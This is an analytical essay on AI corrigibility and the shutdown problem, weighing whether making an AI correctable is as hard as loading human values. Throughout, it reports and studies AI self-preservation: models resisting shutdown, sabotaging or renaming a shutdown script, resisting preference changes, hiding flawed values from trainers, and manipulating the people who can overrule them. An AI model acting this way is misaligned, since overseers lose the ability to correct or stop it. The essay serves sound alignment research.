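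Shutdown tests show that language models comply far more often when their instructions are clear. Thorstad reports that in an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, Grok 4 resisted 67% of the time after a clarified instruction to comply, but only 2% of the time after being told that shutdown took priority over everything else. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) describes a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which counted anything short of immediate compliance as a failure. The model complied in 7% of runs without advance instructions about shutdown and in 84% with them. In some of the remaining runs, it tried to rename the shutdown script or make it impossible to run. When told that shutdown outranked its maths problems, it complied in all 1,000 runs, and it did so again when also told that a newer model would replace it. The paper attributes the failures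 to ambiguous instructions rather than a drive to survive. One reader replied that the model had still reasoned from its task to avoiding shutdown, and had only given clear instructions more weight. Biyani and colleagues found that when models couldn't check who was asking, in 77% of failures to comply the model neither refused nor asked for a delay, but kept working.

This evidence fits an agent that weighs a stop order against its task and usually puts the order first if somebody makes that priority clear. It neither establishes nor refutes the second premise, which concerns more capable agents with more settled goals. The premise could still hold because developers increasingly train models on long tasks, and the reader who disagreed with Google DeepMind expects such training to strengthen the kind of reasoning that leads to resistance.

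### How much correction a task requires

People use "corrigible" to describe anything from one narrow property of an AI to its whole character. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, uses the word very broadly in a 2017 post also titled *Corrigibility*. He wants an AI that helps him find out whether he built the right AI, keeps him informed, helps him clarify his preferences, and leaves him in control of his resources.

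At the other extreme, *Simplifying Corrigibility* reduces the idea to not resisting shutdown or a change of goals. It treats the requirement about successor agents as a separate problem, since a corrigible AI could cause a disaster by building an uncontrollable AI just as it could by steering a huge asteroid into the Earth. It proposes preventing both by making the AI prefer small, reversible effects. This simplifies corrigibility but requires more of low-impact measures, which already have trouble with helpers.

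Thorstad asks only that an AI care enough about human wishes to stop when people warn it of a catastrophe. The operators of a task-limited AI need somewhat more, but they may not need everything on Christiano's list. For a small job, they may be able to rely on permissions and physical controls, with very little corrigibility in the AI itself.

The argument could therefore go wrong by using the word in two senses. If a task needs only the narrow property, evidence that the broad one is hard to achieve doesn't show that the task-limited strategy faces serious problems. However, most of MIRI's failed attempts concerned the narrow property. Requiring only that property removes many difficulties, but not the one the theorems describe.

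The fourth premise compares that difficulty with the difficulty of loading human values. "As hard" could refer to the length of the specification, its stability as the system grows more capable, its tolerance of error, or how easily people can check it, and the answer depends on which is meant.

### Length of the specification

A description of corrigibility is probably shorter than a description of human values. Even Yudkowsky believes that corrigibility probably has a simpler core than the whole of human values, though he doubts that anyone could find it or teach it through labelled examples.

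Christiano shares the intuition and is more hopeful about teaching it. He argues that even a rough model of human preferences can predict that somebody who presses a robot's off button wants it to stop, and that people dislike lies. Judging whether a described plan misleads somebody should be much easier than inventing a clever deception. Yudkowsky has objected that this seems easy only from a human point of view.

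Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, count the complexity of human values among the problems facing current approaches. Harms, a researcher at MIRI, would instead make corrigibility an AI's only goal. In his version, the AI aims to empower its principal, the person or group it works for, without manipulating them. This goal is short to state only because "empower" and "manipulate" stand for many judgements. Thornley's doubt that any simple rule determines what counts as manipulation applies here too.

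Designers might not have to write those judgements out. A reader of *Simplifying Corrigibility* argued that language models already understand instructions and manipulation well enough for designers to rely on that understanding. A reply pointed out that "follow instructions" leaves a lot open, since an AI that wanted to follow as many instructions as possible might arrange to receive trillions of easy ones every second. It might also instruct itself to ignore all later instructions.

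Using concepts a model has already learned would also shorten the specification of human values, because models learn about manipulation, fairness, grief and friendship from the same text. Corrigibility would keep some of its advantage, since designers of a task-limited AI only have to cover the judgements that arise in its particular jobs. The fourth premise is probably false in this first sense.

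### Stability as the system grows more capable

The premise is strongest here. MIRI calls corrigibility "anti-natural", meaning that it conflicts with the kind of thinking that makes a planner effective.

*Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* uses an old joke to explain why an AI would have a reason to keep most goals. A man says he is glad he doesn't like spinach, because if he liked it he would eat it, and he can't bear it. The joke works because liking spinach would remove his only objection to eating it. But he would refuse a pill that made him want to commit murder, however happy it might make him later, because his present values concern the victims. Most goals are like his objection to murder. An AI that wants to fill the world with titanium cubes has a reason to keep wanting them, since there will be fewer cubes if it stops.

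An AI's tendency to preserve its goals protects good goals as well as bad ones. A sovereign AI with the right values would try to keep them as it rewrote itself, so its growing intelligence would help its designers. A corrigible AI has to let people replace its goals, even though its current goals usually give it reason not to. MIRI thinks designers could make special exceptions for when people are correcting the AI, but that such exceptions are much more fragile than a unified set of motives. It expects that trying to make an AI both very capable and very corrigible would damage one quality or the other.

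Jeremy Gillen, in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025), compares the difficulty to that of being a stable rule utilitarian, someone who tries to do the most good by following rules. Someone who fully trusts their own judgement does better by breaking a rule whenever that would do more good. To keep following the rules, they must never become confident in certain parts of their reasoning, even as they become confident about nearly everything else. Gillen thinks this is easy to build into a toy model but would be an impressive achievement in a realistic general reasoner.

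*Simplifying Corrigibility* gives one of several replies. It accepts that corrigibility is partly anti-natural, and defines an anti-natural property more exactly as one that a ranking of final outcomes can't straightforwardly capture. It argues that, of the properties that make up corrigibility, only non-resistance to modification fits this definition. Designers can put the others into the AI's goal, for example by ranking outcomes higher if they are easier to reverse. An AI that didn't resist modification and wanted roughly what people want would then try to give itself those other properties.

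A reader objected that nobody could tell from the state of the physical universe in a hundred years whether somebody had been manipulated in 2032. This is a good objection, because a ranking of final outcomes can't penalise manipulation that leaves no trace in them. The reply was that a preference for small, reversible effects could prevent manipulation for long enough to build a fully aligned AI, though nobody yet has the tools to instil such a preference.

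Christiano proposes an act-based agent, which tries to satisfy its overseer's short-term preferences about what it does, instead of an agent with a long-range goal that shutdown would frustrate. If the overseer presses the off button, the agent turns off because the overseer prefers that. It doesn't have to treat the press as evidence, and nobody has to balance its incentives. Christiano also expects powerful AI to normally have preferences about its own utility function, as people do, whereas Omohundro treated such preferences as an odd exception to his argument.

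Yudkowsky doubts that training would produce an act-based agent. Natural selection rewarded people's ancestors for leaving descendants, yet people don't defer to natural selection. Similarly, rewarding an AI for deference may produce an AI that acts deferentially for other reasons. His objection doesn't show that an act-based agent would be unstable if developers did create one.

Harms tries to remove the conflict by making corrigibility the agent's only goal. An agent that wants to cure cancer and is also supposed to be corrigible will sometimes have a reason to resist correction for the sake of the cure. If it works on the cure only because its principal asked, it has no such reason. According to Robert Wiblin's interview with Harms, nobody has followed up the idea with benchmarks, training runs or papers that test it in practice. Harms has also since found that his formal version has serious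 flaws and would give the agent an incentive to become incorrigible and take over the Earth.

Experiments haven't settled whether greater intelligence tends to make a model less corrigible. MIRI points out that Anthropic's model Claude 3 Opus resisted changes to its preferences in a 2024 experiment, as MIRI's theory predicts. A reader of *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* answered that later work found models of similar ability that didn't resist, so ability alone doesn't explain the behaviour. Another reader doubted that we can learn much from such experiments either way, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it.

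If the anti-natural argument is right, corrigibility is harder than value loading in one respect, because a capable agent would help preserve its values but not its willingness to give them up. The argument is strongest for a machine that keeps learning and redesigning itself. The operators of a task-limited AI can forbid that, keep its abilities fixed, and retire it when the job is done. They lose this advantage if the task requires a machine already more capable than the people supervising it.

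### Tolerance of error

An AI with slightly wrong values will probably build successors with the same wrong values, or with worse ones if the copying is imperfect. Christiano argues that a corrigible agent would instead help people improve it and try to build successors that serve them more faithfully, because even if it knows its overseer's preferences only roughly, it knows that the overseer would like it to know them better. On his account, small initial errors would therefore do no lasting harm, and he calls the range of acceptable starting points a "broad basin of attraction".

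The agent has to defer for the right reason. Christiano contrasts such an agent with one that shares its overseer's long-term values and defers because deferring serves them. If their values differed even slightly, that second agent and its overseer would become adversaries, and the agent would no longer be corrigible. In the Berkeley approach, a machine defers because it is unsure what people want. Christiano thinks this machine could fail in the same way, because its model of how people reveal their values will inevitably be somewhat wrong.

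Gillen argues that repeated correction fixes only the faults people can find. He imagines engineers who test a new cargo ship on a lake and must guarantee it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. The tests soon reveal leaks and drag, but to deal with storms, salt and age, the engineers must work out how the ocean will differ from the lake. They can do this because they understand ships.

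Suppose an AI has 100 faults, tests can reveal 80 of them, and each round of repairs removes half of the detectable faults that remain. Ten rounds will probably remove all 80 and leave the other 20. Those hidden faults may appear only after the AI has run large research projects, examined its own habits and improved its own design. Gillen adds that developers often repair a fault by training against examples of it. This removes the visible behaviour, but developers may not know whether they have removed the cause or taught the AI to pass the test.

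The AI could help look for hidden faults, but it would also have to guess how it will change. It might be unaware of its future aims, just as a person may not discover that they want something until it comes within reach. Gillen concludes that this route is nearly certain to fail. He bases the estimate on trying to imagine faults that no test would catch, and admits this could make him too pessimistic. Harms now agrees that the basin metaphor obscures a serious difficulty.

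*A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022) suggests that human values might have a basin of attraction of their own. An AI that cared about what people would endorse on reflection might try to correct errors in its own values. If so, corrigibility would have less of an advantage. But the AI would judge those errors by its own standards, and if the standards were wrong too, people couldn't make it accept their corrections.

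Thorstad's moderate concern for human wishes suggests another way deference could tolerate error. If finishing a job is worth 10 to an agent, it will obey a stop order whenever its aversion to defying the order exceeds 10, whether the figure is 11 or 1,000. A fixed shutdown reward, by contrast, can be too large as well as too small. A valuable enough job can still outweigh the aversion, which also covers only the orders that people actually give.

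Corrigibility therefore seems to tolerate more mistakes than value loading does, as long as people can still see and fix them. This advantage doesn't extend to faults that appear only after the AI can resist correction.

### Ease of checking

Operators can test whether a machine obeys a stop order by giving one. No test of human values is that simple, partly because people disagree about the right answers. Researchers have also proved results about specified corrigible agents, sometimes under strong assumptions, but nobody has a specification of human values to prove results about.

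The parts of corrigibility that matter most are harder to check. A machine can pass every test of obedience and still influence when people decide to give orders. Thornley notes that people will find it hard to tell whether a model always does what they want unless they understand much better how models work inside. They would have the same trouble telling whether it accepts correction or only appears to.

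MIRI's main worry is that developers have to test an AI before it can resist them, then rely on the results once it can. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* compares this to making a colleague, Bob, the pretend dictator of a town to find out how he would behave as the real dictator of a country. Bob knows that the townspeople are watching and can still throw him out, so his good behaviour is weak evidence of what he would do with an army. The comparison applies equally to sovereign and task-limited AIs.

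Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about how much checking is necessary. According to Christiano, Yudkowsky would rely on corrigibility only if people could state it simply enough to formalise and check for themselves, since a more intelligent AI might draw strange conclusions from a principle that once seemed harmless. Christiano hopes that human supervision of each step will shape how the AI reasons, and doesn't expect it to consult an explicit principle. He gives even odds that there is a clean concept of corrigibility that people can state in advance. He also thinks it reasonably likely that known methods could solve the problem, "though not knowably", which may be hard to accept for someone who has to decide whether to switch on a very powerful machine.

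Corrigibility reduces how much people must verify in advance. As Gillen describes MIRI's original idea, designers have to get this one property right the first time and can then improve the rest by trial and error. With a sovereign AI, they would have to get everything right the first time. A task-limited AI is therefore easier to check overall, but if it only appears corrigible, the later checks are worth very little.

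### When value loading would solve the shutdown problem

Thornley uses "Full Alignment" to mean creating an AI that always does what people want. Such an AI would shut down whenever people wanted it to, so if Full Alignment is possible, achieving it would also solve the shutdown problem. The shutdown problem therefore can't be harder than Full Alignment. The two could be equally hard only if every solution to the shutdown problem required giving the AI human values. Some proposals try to avoid that requirement, for example by training agents to have no preference about how long they run.

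Whether a task-limited design is as hard as loading human values depends on what "aligned" means. People want many things from a machine, including that it stop when told to. A sovereign AI that pursued only their good might refuse an order it thought was mistaken. Clark argues that it might also gain by influencing the few people able to overrule it. If ten people in a population of ten thousand hold that power, influencing them puts at most a thousandth of total welfare at risk, so the AI gains whenever freedom from their veto advances its goal by more than that. This calculation assumes that welfare adds up across people, that only those ten suffer, and that the AI sees no benefit in being corrected.

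The solution to value loading must also be complete, because Soares and colleagues wanted the shutdown button for an AI whose goals were wrong. An AI with almost correct values might obey nearly every stop order but refuse the few that conflict with its mistaken values, which are the orders its designers most need it to obey. Partial progress on value loading therefore needn't bring equal progress on the shutdown problem. Full value loading would make corrigibility unnecessary, since an AI with the right goals would shut down because of those goals, but corrigibility can still be harder to keep stable because a corrigible AI has to shut down even when its goals are wrong.

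### Learning values without influencing the answers

Loading human values into an AI would probably rely on learning, since nobody knows how to write those values down. A shutdown button gives the AI one yes-or-no answer about what people want, and learning human values would take a great many such answers.

The AI could therefore gain by influencing the answers, just as an agent with a shutdown button could gain by influencing whether the button is pressed. Suppose a town asks an AI to build either a bridge or a tunnel, whichever the residents choose. The AI's utility function gives up to 10 for building the bridge if they choose it, and up to 6 for building the tunnel if they choose that. By talking them into the bridge, the AI gains 4. Its designers could adjust the utilities to make the two answers worth the same, but this is utility indifference and has the same faults.

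Arbital extends the requirements for an agent with a shutdown button to an AI that learns complicated values. The AI must keep learning from people even if it becomes able to rewrite its own code, and the way it learns must not give it an incentive to manipulate them. The problem that MIRI could not solve in a toy model therefore arises again every time the AI asks a question about human values.

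One proposal is to give the AI a fixed goal of doing whatever its principal wants. Its beliefs about what the principal wants would change as it learned, but its goal would not, so it would have no reason to resist new information. In the discussion of *Simplifying Corrigibility*, someone objected that the AI might still gain by changing what the principal wants, since some wishes are easier to satisfy than others. Designers could remove that incentive by tying the goal to what people wanted before the AI could influence them. But once the AI was confident that it knew those earlier wishes, it would have no reason to listen to later corrections, which is Yudkowsky's problem of fully updated deference.

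Developers could also adjust the AI's values through training, so that the AI doesn't control its own learning. This works while the AI can't tell what the training is for or can't affect it. A more capable AI with imperfect values would have a reason to hide them from its trainers, so developers would need it to accept correction until the training was finished. Otherwise, they would have to finish the training before the AI became capable enough to interfere, then hope that its values survived any later growth in its abilities.

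Value loading therefore avoids the shutdown problem only if it succeeds before the AI can resist. A task-limited AI also needs some knowledge of human values, because its designers have to decide which side effects are harmful and which kinds of persuasion are manipulation, but it needs that knowledge only for the jobs it does. An AI learning all of human values would have to accept correction on every question it hadn't yet settled, while coming to understand the people correcting it well enough to manipulate them.
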